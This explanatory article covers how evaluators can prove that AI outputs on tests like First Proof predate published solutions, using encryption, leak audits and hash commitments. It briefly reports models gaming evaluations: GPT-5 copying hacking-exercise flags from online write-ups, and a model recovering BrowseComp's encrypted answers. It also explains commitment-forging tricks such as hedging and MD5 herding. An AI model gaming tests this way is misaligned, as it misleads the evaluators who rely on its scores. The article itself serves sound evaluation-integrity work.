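# Proving that AI answers came before the published solutions: timestamps, private submission and disclosure timing

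## What must be proved when answers are published after the test

In some evaluations of AI systems, the organisers post new problems but keep their own solutions (the reference answers) sealed for a week or a month, then publish them so that anyone can compare. Whoever reports a result on such a test has to show that the AI's output existed before anyone could have read the solutions. This proof is not needed for an ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers.

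### Why hold the answers back, and why release them

Developers train language models on text collected from the web, which ends up including test questions and their answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks spread quickly to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets, where developers struggle to filter them out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models on 20 benchmarks by letting each model keep writing after it had answered a question. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, went on to write other questions from the same test. Over many runs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, along with the reference code and in one case a typing mistake from the original. When leaked items earned no credit, its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6,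 and it dropped from first of the four models to last.

A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody has published. This is also true of open problems, but an evaluator would learn little from a model's failure on one, since the problem might be out of everyone's reach. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for problems at the research frontier whose solutions are unpublished but privately known, which is a rare combination.

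The organisers could keep those solutions secret for good. FrontierMath does roughly this with several hundred expert-level problems. But as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions, while outsiders can see only 12 examples and have to take the rest on trust. The difficulty is greater with proofs, because a problem can have several correct proofs and at present it takes an expert to recognise one. Publishing the reference answers opens the grading to everybody, and this has already changed results. OpenAI at first believed that it had solved the second First Proof problem, but said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it no longer did, citing the organisers' published commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

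The drawback is that each set of questions can be used only once, and any output that first appears after the answers are published is suspect, even if it was produced without them.

### First Proof

First Proof is a test of this kind, set by eleven mathematicians. On 5 February 2026 they published ten problems from their own research. They had proofs of all ten, each roughly five pages or less, and posted them in encrypted form. They released the proofs at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 13 February. It was already 14 February on the US east coast, which is why Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, dates the release to Valentine's Day. Anyone could enter with any system, and the systems could search the web. The organisers called solutions completed before the release the most credible. In June, however, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026)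 wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* that they had enforced no rules and graded nothing in this first round. Participants had to make their own case for their timing. Google DeepMind e-mailed its outputs to the organisers before the deadline, while OpenAI posted its attempts at midnight, one minute after the release.

### How an answer can reach the output

Contamination here means any route by which the reference answer, or a close variant of it, reaches the model or its operators before the output is final. The three routes are the training data, a web search during the work, and the people running the system.

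Training data is a slow route for a published answer to reach a model, because the answer has to appear somewhere, a developer has to collect it, and a training run has to include it. The answer need not arrive word for word. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups among the sources that keep a problem's structure but change its wording, so a filter for exact matches misses them. It is less clear how much a few leaked copies help. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed near the baseline. At around a hundred copies, they jumped to the ceiling, but the whole gain vanished when the researchers reworded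 the problems or changed the numbers. These thresholds probably do not apply to leading systems, because the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters, far fewer than any leading system, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

A training cutoff, the date after which no new data entered the model's training, would not have been enough to rule out this route for First Proof. OpenAI used a model that was still in training during the week of the test. James R. Lee, a researcher there, said it solved problems 9 and 10 early on and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. Nothing suggests that the sealed answers entered that training run, but a developer in this position still has to account for what the model was trained on that week, and a cutoff date for an earlier version doesn't cover that data.

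Web search is much faster, since a model that can look things up needs no further training. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied three search agents from Perplexity. For about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written benchmark, the agents retrieved a copy of the dataset with its answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Across the benchmarks in the study, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% when the researchers blocked that site. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, found on medical benchmarks that an agent that had retrieved the leaked answer was right more than 95% of the time and tended to drop its own line of reasoning. They also count weaker leaks, such as a page that contains the source text of a question without the answer.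 A weaker leak may help only a little with a multiple-choice question, but it could remove most of the difficulty of a proof, because the hard part is often finding a key lemma or a hint at the strategy.

An agent with web search can find a solution during the test even when the questions are newer than the model's training cutoff. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes this point in a review of its own test logs from late 2025. In those logs, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three hacking exercises by downloading online write-ups and copying the secret strings it was supposed to obtain by breaking in.

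A human operator who has read the reference answer can put an idea from it into a prompt or, much less visibly, say "try again" at the right moments. Eight of the ten First Proof questions ask whether something is true, is possible or exists. In their own trials, Abouzaid and colleagues saw systems argue for the wrong side. On question 1 a model deduced the opposite of the correct conclusion from a false premise, and in some outputs on question 9 systems denied the existence of algebraic relations that do exist. An operator who knows only that the answer to question 1 is "no" can discard every draft that concludes "yes". This takes one bit of information and no typed mathematics, and the transcript of the surviving draft shows no sign of the operator's help.

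OpenAI reported that for some problems it presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment. Such a choice can also draw on the reference answer unless the operator makes it before that answer is available, even if every draft was written earlier.

### The timeline

Five moments are enough to state precisely what an evaluator has to show.

| Symbol | Event | In First Proof's first round |
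|---|---|---|
| Tq | The questions become public | 5 February 2026 |
| Ts | The output takes its final form | Different for each participant, and the thing to be shown |
| Ta | First exposure: someone could find a usable version of the answer | At the latest Tr; possibly earlier, question by question |
| Tr | The organisers release the reference answer | 13 February, 11:59 p.m. Pacific |
| Td | The developer discloses the output | For OpenAI, 14 February, 12:00 a.m. Pacific |

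The output must have been final before any usable version of the answer could be found (Ts < Ta). Since the release exposes the answer, Ta is never later than Tr. An output that meets this condition therefore also satisfies Ts < Tr, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose a co-author's lecture notes with the full argument go online on 10 February and a developer finalizes its output on 12 February. The output predates the official release by more than a day, but all three kinds of contamination are still possible.

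In practice people mostly prove Ts < Tr, because the organisers announce Tr to the minute. Nobody announces Ta, so an evaluator has to estimate it by searching for leaks separately for each question. The estimate moves back whenever somebody finds an older trace, such as the sketch of a proof for the first problem that had been on its contributor's homepage for some time. If such a trace is good enough to count as a usable version, Ta comes before Tq and no output on that question can meet the condition.

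Participants can also bring Ta forward for one another. First Proof invited people to share their results online while the week was still running. If one entrant posts a correct proof on the third day, everyone else's search agents can then find it on the web. The Ramanujan Challenge, a set of ten problems about formulas for constants such as π, was open during July 2026. Ramanujan Machine (2026), the group behind it, addressed this problem by asking entrants not to publish complete solutions before the deadline of 1 August.

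Ts applies only to one exact version of a document. OpenAI asked its model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented on them, and whatever each revision changed needs a new Ts. The preprint that the company described on 20 February contains the ten proof attempts and a new appendix on its prompts, and the proofs' date does not apply to that appendix.

No record gives Ts directly. A timestamp t shows that the document existed no later than t, so Ts ≤ t, and an evaluator therefore checks whether t < Ta. The simplest timestamp is the publication date, which gives t = Td. Publishing before the release leaves little room to dispute the date, but it also gives every other participant a possible answer and so makes their Ta earlier. If the developer waits until after the release, the other participants are protected, but publication no longer proves that the output came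 first. Most techniques for dating an output are designed to avoid this conflict by fixing t early and keeping the contents private until later.

### Three claims in one sentence

"The AI solved it before the answers came out" contains three claims that need different evidence: that the output existed by a given time, that the AI produced it, and that it was not influenced by the reference answer. A timestamp directly supports only the first.

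A timestamp does not show who wrote a proof, since a person's proof can be timestamped as easily as a machine's. Human authorship was a realistic possibility in First Proof. OpenAI itself remarked that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in one week, about as long as the test lasted. Howlett reports that the rules barred human mathematical input, but that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. In their comparison of the first two rounds, Abouzaid and colleagues list the autonomy of the first-round systems as "Not verified". Only evidence about the process can help establish authorship: full transcripts, a log of every run, or a repeat of the run by somebody else.

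A timestamp supports the claim that an AI answer is independent of the reference answer, but only indirectly. If t < Ta, the reference answer had not yet been published, so it could not have been found in a public source. Inferring independence from this also assumes that nobody involved had private access. For any set of solved but unpublished problems, the contributors have access from the beginning, as does anyone who has worked with them or checked their proofs. The dates therefore have to come with an account of who on the developer's side knew what.

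An output can also be independent of the published solutions when no date shows that it came first. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a run on First Proof's third set of problems, whose solutions came out on 14 October 2026. Its experimenters worked offline and removed the organisers' advance descriptions of the solutions from the problem pages. The outputs may well be independent of the published answers, but the only evidence for this is the offline protocol.

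Correctness is a further matter again. OpenAI's failed attempt at the second problem has the same date as its better ones.

### The steps in order

An evaluator who wants all of this to hold up takes roughly these steps:

1. Seal the reference answers, and search for earlier versions of them in order to estimate Ta for each question.
2. Publish a hash of the output (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which does not reveal its contents) before the deadline, and the document itself afterwards.
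3. Take the time from a clock that the developer does not control.
4. Send the full outputs privately to the organisers before the deadline.
5. Decide when to announce, and get someone outside the developer to confirm the timing and the mathematics.
6. Report the human help, the selection among drafts and the attempts that failed.
7. Where possible, choose a test design in which nobody needs to prove the timing, for instance one where the organisers run the systems themselves.
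8. Judge any output produced after the release by separate and stricter rules.

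## Sealing the reference answers and checking for earlier leaks

### How an encrypted release works

Organisers who publish questions first and answers later can encrypt the answers, which means scrambling the file with a secret key so that nobody can read it without that key. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Write the complete reference answers before any participant sees the questions.
2. Encrypt the file.
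3. Publish the encrypted file together with the questions, and announce a release time.
4. Publish the key at that time, so that anyone who saved the encrypted file can open it.

The First Proof organisers put their encrypted file on the project's website. When Abouzaid and colleagues reprinted the solutions in March, they said the text was identical to what they had encrypted on 5 February.

The procedure stops organisers from changing an answer after they have seen the participants' work. This matters for questions like problem 10, which asks for a fast way to solve a large system of linear equations arising from incomplete data. Its contributor, Tamara Kolda, wrote that the best AI solution in the organisers' own trials was better than the official one, and she plans to borrow from it. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*.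 By their account, each step of the official method takes time proportional to qnr, where q is the number of observed data points and n and r are two other sizes in the problem. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, found a method that takes n²r + nr², which does not depend on q. The comparison is meaningful because the organisers could not improve the official answer after 5 February.

The organisers run the website that held the encrypted First Proof file, so in principle they could have replaced it later. The proof therefore only works if somebody else saved the file on the first day.

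Whether an encrypted file commits the organiser to one set of answers also depends on the cipher. The simplest cipher, the one-time pad, combines a message m with a random key k of the same length to give c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ compares the two bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For any other message m′ of that length, the key k′ = c ⊕ m′ decrypts the same file to m′. A dishonest organiser could therefore publish c, read the participants' submissions, and choose the key afterwards. Ciphers with short keys make this much harder, but with some common ones an organiser who plans ahead can build a single file that decrypts to either of two prepared documents, say a "yes" answer and a "no" answer, depending on the key. Publishing a hash of the readable answers next to the encrypted file solves this problem, because in practice a hash matches only one document.

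Even a perfect seal does not establish Ta, the moment of first exposure, because the same proof may also be posted on its author's homepage.

### Who holds the key

Until the release, anyone with the key can read every answer, and many people can read one answer without the key because they worked on it. Each First Proof problem came from a different member of the team, and several members had worked with outside collaborators. For example, Martin Hairer wrote the solution to problem 1 with Jacopo Peroni, and the proof behind problem 5 came from joint work by Andrew Blumberg, Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson. A leaked key would have been worse than a leak by any one of these people because it would have exposed all ten answers. Organisers can limit the damage by encrypting each answer with a separate key.

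They can also split a key among several holders. The organiser picks a random polynomial f of degree k − 1 whose value f(0) is the key, and gives each holder one point on its graph. Any k holders can reconstruct f and so the key, while k − 1 holders learn nothing about the key. With five holders and k = 3, two dishonest holders can't recover the key on their own, and the other three can still recover it if two lose their points.

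An answer can even be hidden from its owner. Paradigm (2026), an investment firm, did this with the solution to K4, a passage of coded text on Jim Sanborn's sculpture Kryptos. The firm's system uses one-way functions and secure hardware to check submitted solutions without anyone at the firm seeing what Sanborn wrote. Each guess costs $1, to discourage people from trying every possibility. This method suits a short text with one correct wording, but it would not suit First Proof, because a system that only compares texts cannot recognise a different correct proof, and the organisers wanted to publish their solutions eventually.

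Time-lock encryption aims to make a file open at a set time without anyone having to hand over the key. One method hides the key behind a puzzle that takes a predictable amount of computing. The organiser multiplies two large primes p₁ and p₂ to get N, and hides the key behind a^(2^s) mod N, which is a starting number a squared s times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. The organiser knows the primes, so they can finish quickly by first reducing the exponent 2^s modulo (p₁ − 1)(p₂ − 1). Everyone else has to do all s squarings in order, because each needs the previous result, so adding computers doesn't help. At ten million squarings a second, an eight-day lock needs about seven trillion squarings. But a machine twice as fast would open the file after four days, so the puzzle is a poor fit for a deadline set to the minute.

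A network of independent servers can release the answers much closer to the planned time. The servers jointly publish a new digital signature at fixed intervals, and the organiser encrypts the answers so that the signature for a chosen future time will decrypt them. Nobody has to act at the release time, but participants must trust that too few servers will collude to produce that signature early. The organiser also cannot postpone the release if something goes wrong.

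With both designs, the people who wrote the answers still know them, so time-locking is most useful when participants distrust a central key holder more than they distrust the contributors.

Encryption offers little protection if the key is public from the start. In 2026, a model recovered the encrypted answers to BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark whose decryption key was public, and Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's scores on it after flagging "unintended solutions".

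### Searching for earlier versions

A leak audit is a search for earlier versions of the answers. It naturally starts with the contributors, who know whether their material has appeared on homepages, in lecture notes, slides or recorded talks, or in drafts sent to colleagues. The next step is to search the web and web archives, because taking a page down does not remove the archived copies. The hardest part is finding published results that are nearly the same as the answer, perhaps stated for a different dimension or in the vocabulary of another field.

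AI systems are good at this kind of search, and the First Proof organisers used them for it. Over a few weeks they ran about 20 candidate questions through Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and later GPT-5.2 Pro. They rejected a question if a system found an earlier answer that the authors hadn't known about. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues tightened the test and looked for any closely related proof that would settle the question. They dropped two problems at this stage. A model immediately reduced one of them to a known result. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the author asked to withdraw the problem.

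Pre-testing sends unpublished questions to a company that may keep them. The First Proof organisers turned off the setting that lets vendors train on conversations, but Abouzaid and colleagues reported that Google still retained the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Their last trials took place on 4 and 5 February, so by those figures Google would have deleted its copies by 8 February, while OpenAI would have kept its copies until early March, about three weeks after the release. As the organisers read the terms, OpenAI may keep a chat longer once it has removed the link to the user, and Google may keep chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have looked at them.

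The organisers' published prompts contain the questions but no human proofs, so the retained logs were much less sensitive than the sealed file. The logs still posed some risk, because the models' attempts included an essentially correct answer to problem 9 and a correct one to problem 10, and both vendors later reported results on the test. Nothing suggests that anyone at either company consulted the logs, but outsiders cannot check this. For the second batch, the organisers allowed contributors to discuss their problems with AI systems only under zero data retention.

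### What the audit missed or found late

In the paper that introduced the questions, the organisers wrote that the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum. This claim turned out to be too strong. The comments they published with the solutions on 13 February describe earlier traces of three problems.

Problem 1 is to determine whether a certain probability measure from quantum field theory still has the same sets of probability zero after a smooth shift. The answer is no. Hairer, who contributed the problem, had earlier posted a note on his homepage with a very short sketch of the proof. In the organisers' trials, a GPT Pro model found the note, quoted it, and wrongly described it as containing a detailed proof. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* calls the problem "contaminated", but adds that the models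 failed to fill in the gaps. The note revealed the answer and some of the method, but left most of the proof to be worked out.

Problem 9 is to find polynomial equations that test whether a four-index array of scale factors is simply a product of four lists of numbers. Its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published a theorem with Miao and Lerman in 2024 on the three-index version, and wrote that a model which found and understood that paper would have a "warm-start". Scientific American describes the existing proof as nearly identical, which is a stronger claim than Kileel's. The proof still had to be extended from three indices to four.

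It is hard to tell whether the 2024 paper helped. The best answer in the organisers' trials came from a run in which they told the model not to search the web. That answer used the same equations as Kileel but gave a different proof that they work. If the model followed the instruction, it did not look up the paper during the run, though the paper may have been in its training data. Google DeepMind's proof also uses these equations and cites no earlier work, so we cannot tell from its text whether the paper helped there either.

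For problem 10, the trace was older and nobody on the team knew about it. After reading the AI solution that improved on the official one, Kolda searched for "subsampled kronecker product matvec" and found the AI solution's main idea in a 2016 preprint. A search for copies of the sealed answer would never have found this preprint, because the sealed answer did not contain the idea. The preprint still gave an early route to a correct solution that was better than the sealed one.

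These cases got past the audit for different reasons. The selection rule excluded only earlier answers unknown to the authors, and Hairer and Kileel knew their own work. A rule requiring contributors to list every related note and paper would have caught both. Kolda's search terms came from the AI's solution. Authors auditing a problem will naturally look for the method they used and can easily miss a different one. The organisers therefore need to repeat the audit after the outputs come in, using search terms taken from those outputs.

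A stricter auditor might have gone further. Blumberg wrote that his proof for problem 5 and the AI attempts all closely follow the outline of an earlier paper by Hill and Yarnall. Google DeepMind described its solution as a generalisation of a theorem from that paper. A published solution to a similar problem can also mislead models. On problem 3, models often replaced the polynomials in the question with simpler ones, for which Ayyer, Martin and Williams had already published a solution, and so answered the wrong question.

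Feng and colleagues note that problem 7 had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book by its contributor, Shmuel Weinberger, but that its solution remained unpublished until the First Proof release. Anyone could have worked on the problem for years before the test, but Ta does not change because the book published only the question.

### The scores without problems 1, 9 and 10

Feng and colleagues reported that Aletheia had solved six of the ten problems: 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. OpenAI considered five of its attempts likely to be correct: 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Scientific American reported that publicly available models answered only problems 9 and 10 correctly in the organisers' trials. The table shows how these results change as the list of excluded problems grows.

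| Problems left out | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Public models, organisers' trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 (60%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 9 and 10 | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0 of 8 |
| 1, 9 and 10 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | 0 of 7 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 10 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 6 |

Leaving out all three problems with known traces removes two solved problems from each company's count. Neither company had counted problem 1 as solved, so removing it shrinks the total without lowering either count, which limits the fall in the percentages. For Google DeepMind, the doubt about problem 8 matters more than the rescoring. Five of the seven experts consulted rated that solution correct, and without it the result would be 3 of the 7 remaining problems.

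Without problems 9 and 10, which resemble results in earlier papers, the public models have no correct solutions left. These were also the first two problems that OpenAI's unreleased model solved. The earlier papers may have made them easier, or the problems may have been easy anyway, which could help explain why similar results already existed. Ten problems are too few to separate the two explanations.

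One can object that nothing needs correcting, because the organisers allowed web search to make the test resemble real research, and mathematicians build on published work all the time. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." A participant whose model found Kileel's 2024 paper and extended it to four indices did what the rules allowed.

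This is correct under the rules, and the lower scores are not an accusation. But a closely related published result makes the scores harder to interpret, because it is hard to tell a system's problem-solving ability from its ability to search. Abouzaid and colleagues chose unpublished questions for that reason.

The second batch shows how much a published proof of a related problem can help. Richard Schwartz contributed a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years before he published a proof in 2025. He worded the variant so that no result from his paper would apply directly. Before the test, he wrote that a good graduate student who knew the published proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might work on it for years. Abouzaid and colleagues gave each of the four systems 24 hours for the whole set of ten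 problems. Three of them solved Schwartz's problem, all by translating his published proof into the new setting, which takes skill but is not the same as finding a proof. Several of the solutions reused his terminology and even the labels in his argument without citing him.

It therefore makes sense to report both scores. The full score better indicates what a mathematician with a library and an AI system can expect. The reduced score comes closer to measuring performance on proofs that nobody has published. It also fits the timing condition, since an AI output cannot precede a usable answer from 2016.

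The reduced score has its own weakness because somebody has to decide which relatives count. Removing problem 5 lowers OpenAI's result from 43% to 33%, so anyone who decides after seeing the results can pick the number they prefer. In the second batch, contributors had to write down before the test how novel and difficult their argument was and what strategy it used. Fixing the list of exclusions at the same point would remove most of the freedom to choose a preferred score.

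### Answers from other participants

Because First Proof let people post results during the week, Ta can differ between participants. For a given participant and problem, Ta is the earliest of three times: the official release, the first usable trace in the older literature, and the first usable answer posted by anyone other than that participant.

Armstrong, Kempe and Munos describe a possible leak by this route in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, which reports AI solutions to problems 3 and 10 that they were still checking when they wrote it. During one run, their model brought up a very recent write-up of a theorem "suspiciously close" to the one it needed. They suspected that a fellow competitor had posted it, and from then on told their models not to use references from 2026. They do not say which problem this was or when it happened, and the write-up's origin remains a guess.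 Their fix was only partial, because this instruction cannot undo what a model has already read in the same session, and it relies on the model obeying and on web pages having correct dates.

Some participants left dated records. Althofer and Wolz (2026), in *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition*, list answers to all ten questions with dates from 9 to 12 February. They posted most of these as papers of two to seven pages, and say that most were not fully satisfying. They supplied the dates themselves, and the page is dated 20 February, so it does not prove that a rival could have downloaded the answers on the dates listed. Corneli (2026), in *A First Proof Sprint*, worked on all ten problems from 11 to 13 February and kept the drafts in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with more than two hundred recorded changes. Those records show how the work developed, but not whether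 outsiders could see the repository before the deadline.

Many of the posted answers would have misled a reader. Corneli lists problem 1 as closed, with a proof that appears to reach the wrong conclusion. Its outline includes the claim that the measure in question is absolutely continuous with respect to a simpler one, the free field. In his comments on the problem, Hairer identifies a claim of this kind as the error that misled models. An evaluator who finds an early post still has to judge whether it was usable, because a wrong proof doesn't make Ta earlier just by being online.

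A correct posted proof can be useful to others very quickly. Problem 6 asks whether there is a constant c > 0 such that every network has a certain kind of subset containing at least a fraction cε of its points, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. A larger c makes a stronger result. Althofer and Wolz, two retired hobbyists, got only a partial proof during the open week. After OpenAI posted a proof with c = 1/256, they gave it to ChatGPT 5.2, a public model. On 19 February, five days after the post, they listed a two-page improvement to 1/20, and less than two hours later they listed another, to 3/40. Only AI systems seem to have checked these results, and improving a constant is easier than finding the first proof. But if OpenAI had posted its proof on 9 February, Althofer and Wolz could have made the same improvements before the deadline.

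The risk grows with each day a participant keeps working. Feng and colleagues write that they could not validate Aletheia's credited proof of problem 7 before the deadline, partly because it appeared late. They also ran one version of the agent on problems 2, 5 and 9 only on the evening of 13 February, although they did not use those runs for the answers they put forward. By then, other participants had had eight days to post.

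Organisers can reduce this exposure by asking everyone to hold back full solutions until the deadline, as the Ramanujan Challenge did. If they have not, the most direct evidence is a timestamped log of every page the system opened, which an evaluator can compare with what was online at the time. Without such a log, the cautious assumption is that a system with web access could have read anything public when it produced its final version.

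## Publishing a hash before the deadline and the document after it

A participant who wants to show that they had a proof early, without revealing it to rivals, can publish its hash before the solutions are released and the proof itself afterwards.

### The procedure

The usual hash function for this purpose is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). A participant who wants to commit to an answer takes these steps:

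1. Put the final answer into one file, together with the name of the participant and of the test.
2. Generate a nonce of at least 128 random bits and write it into the file on a labelled line of its own.
3. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the file.
4. Publish the hash before the release time.
5. Publish the exact file, including the nonce, after the release time.

Anyone can then download the file, compute its hash and compare it with the published hash. On Linux, the command `sha256sum` followed by the file name computes the hash. The participant's name belongs in the file because a rival could otherwise copy the hash, claim it as their own, and use the real file as proof once it is public.

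Researchers already use this procedure to fix their plans before an experiment. For *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a randomised study of programs that language models build from written theories, the researchers sealed their plan on 4 August, before they drew the random assignment. They print the file's length (101,629 bytes), its SHA-256 hash and the commands for recomputing both, so readers can check for themselves that the plan is unchanged. Whether readers can trust the date depends on who vouches for when the hash appeared.

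### Binding and hiding

A commitment is binding if its author cannot produce two different documents that both match it. It is hiding if nobody else can work out the document from the published value before the author reveals it.

Binding requires a collision-resistant hash function, one for which nobody can in practice find two different files with the same hash. Making it infeasible to match the hash of a given file is not enough, because a dishonest participant writes both documents and can adjust both until the hashes agree. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash. For SHA-256 that is 2^128, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38.

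To hide a document, a hash function must at least be preimage resistant, meaning that nobody can find a file that produces a given hash. This offers no protection when there are few possible files, because a rival can hash each one and look for a match. A preimage-resistant function could also reveal a few bits of its input. The usual argument that a nonce hides the answer therefore relies on a stronger assumption, that the hash of a file looks random if part of the file is random and unknown. Cryptographers haven't proved this for SHA-256, but they know of no attack that would work here.

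### Answers short enough to guess

Suppose a question has a three-digit answer. A participant believes that it is 123 and publishes the SHA-256 hash of those three characters alone:

`a665a45920422f9d417e4867efdc4fb8a04a1f3fff1fa07e998e86f7f7a27ae3`

A rival hashes 000, 001, 002 and so on, and finds the match on the 124th try. A laptop can hash all 1,000 candidates in a small fraction of a second. The participant has in effect posted the answer, and everyone else's search agents can get it too.

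With a 128-bit nonce in the file, the rival has to test 2^128 possible nonces for each of the 1,000 answers. At a trillion hashes a second, testing them all for one answer would take about ten billion billion years. But the nonce has to be long and random. A four-digit number would give only ten million candidates in total, which the rival could test within seconds.

The nonce also needs to be clearly separated from the answer. If the participant writes the nonce directly after the answer, the string 1234567… could later pass for the answer 123 with a nonce beginning 4567, or the answer 12 with a nonce beginning 34567. Putting the nonce on a labelled line or giving it a fixed length prevents this.

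A full proof is much harder to guess than a number, since its author makes thousands of small choices of wording and notation. But a long file can still be easy to guess if a program fills in a standard twenty-page report and only the final number varies. A rival with the same program then has no more candidates to try than if the number had been hashed alone. Adding a nonce takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to leave it out.

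### Many commitments, one reveal

A nonce doesn't stop a participant from hedging. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers. A participant can write a file for each set, add a different nonce to each, and publish all 1,024 hashes before the deadline. After the answers are published, the participant opens the one correct commitment and doesn't mention the rest. The file matches its hash, and the hash was published before the deadline, so a reader who sees only that commitment will find nothing wrong.

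The remedy is to limit the number of commitments and make them all visible. Organisers can give each participant one slot in a public registry and ignore hashes posted elsewhere, such as on throwaway social media accounts. The Ramanujan Challenge kept a similar public table, in which Ramanujan Machine listed each submitter, hash and time.

Even with a single slot, a participant can hedge by putting the 1,024 hashes into a list and registering only the hash of the list. This works if the rules let the participant reveal just one line of the list and the file behind it. Organisers therefore have to require participants to publish everything that a registered hash covers.

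A complete registry is also useful when nobody cheats. If 1,024 people each answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and commit honestly to the result, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. A news story about that person alone would be misleading, but readers could check the registry to see how many others tried.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons not to release the files behind a hash. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, gives hashes for 41 supporting files that the researchers could not attach because the preprint server accepted only a single PDF. They offer most of the files on request, but withhold three because they contain a private network address. If a file is released later, readers can use its hash to check that it is the original. Until then, they have only the researchers' description of the contents, and a contest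 should give no credit for a hash whose document has not been released.

Long proofs are much harder to hedge than short answers. A participant with no mathematical ability can prepare one file that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", and reveal whichever turns out to be right. If each file must also prove its answer, at least one of them must contain an error, and revealing the other helps only if its proof is sound.

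A participant can still choose among real attempts. If a system's drafts are independent and each has a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 20 is correct is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A participant who publishes hashes of all 20 and reveals only the draft that best agrees with the reference answer can therefore make a 10% success rate look like one of about 88%. If only one hash is allowed, the participant has to pick a draft before seeing the reference answer, and picking correctly is a large part of the task.

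### One hash for several documents

If the hash function is broken, one hash can match several documents, and a registry doesn't help. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced on 30 November that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the result. They said they would keep the prediction secret to avoid influencing voters, and published its hash under MD5, an older 128-bit hash function. On the same page, they explained that they had prepared twelve PDFs, each naming a different winner and all with the same MD5 hash. They showed ten of them, including files for Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and held back two.

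Xiaoyun Wang and co-authors had shown in 2004 that MD5 was not collision resistant, but their colliding files were strings of random-looking characters. Stevens and colleagues used a stronger method, called a chosen-prefix collision, which starts with two different documents and adds computed data to each until MD5's internal state is the same for both. If the files are identical from that point on, their hashes match. The researchers hid the computed data in an invisible image in each PDF. No file contained a second candidate's name, even at the level of individual bits, so a reader with only one file would not have known that eleven others existed.

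Joining twelve documents took eleven collisions, each of which took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and an ordinary quad-core PC. The researchers began with eight documents and easily added four more after the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced. In *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (2012), the three researchers describe using the same weakness to get a commercial authority to sign a harmless website certificate whose signature was also valid for a second certificate, which would have let them issue certificates of their own.

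The idea of forging predictions this way came from Kelsey and Kohno's *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (2005). In their slides, they imagine a Nostradamus who publishes an MD5 hash in a newspaper advertisement in January 2006. A year later he reveals a document containing the correct closing prices of the S&P 500 shares, along with some "rambling predictions" that make the document's hash match the published one.

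Their attack uses the way in which MD5 reads a file. The function works through the file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one, and the state after the last block is the hash. The forger proceeds as follows:

1. Choose 2^k different internal states and compute blocks that merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, until all of them lead to a single final value H. Publish H.
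2. Wait for the outcome, then write it at the beginning of a new document.
3. Try random connecting blocks until the internal state equals one of the 2^k starting states. For an n-bit hash this takes about 2^(n−k) attempts.
4. Add the stored blocks that lead from that state to H.

A larger k means less work in the third step and more in the first. For a 128-bit hash, the best balance is at a k of about 41, where the third step takes about 2^87 attempts, the amount of work Kelsey and Kohno give.

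For a test with long proofs, herding is more worrying than the election stunt. The twelve PDFs had to exist before the hash did, so a participant without a proof would have had nothing to put in them. With herding, the participant can publish a hash, read the reference answer, and only then write the proof, so the length of the document no longer protects against hedging. In the Cryptopals exercise *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, programmers use the same method to forge a prediction of all 2,430 scores in a baseball season, which have far too many possible combinations to cover with separate files.

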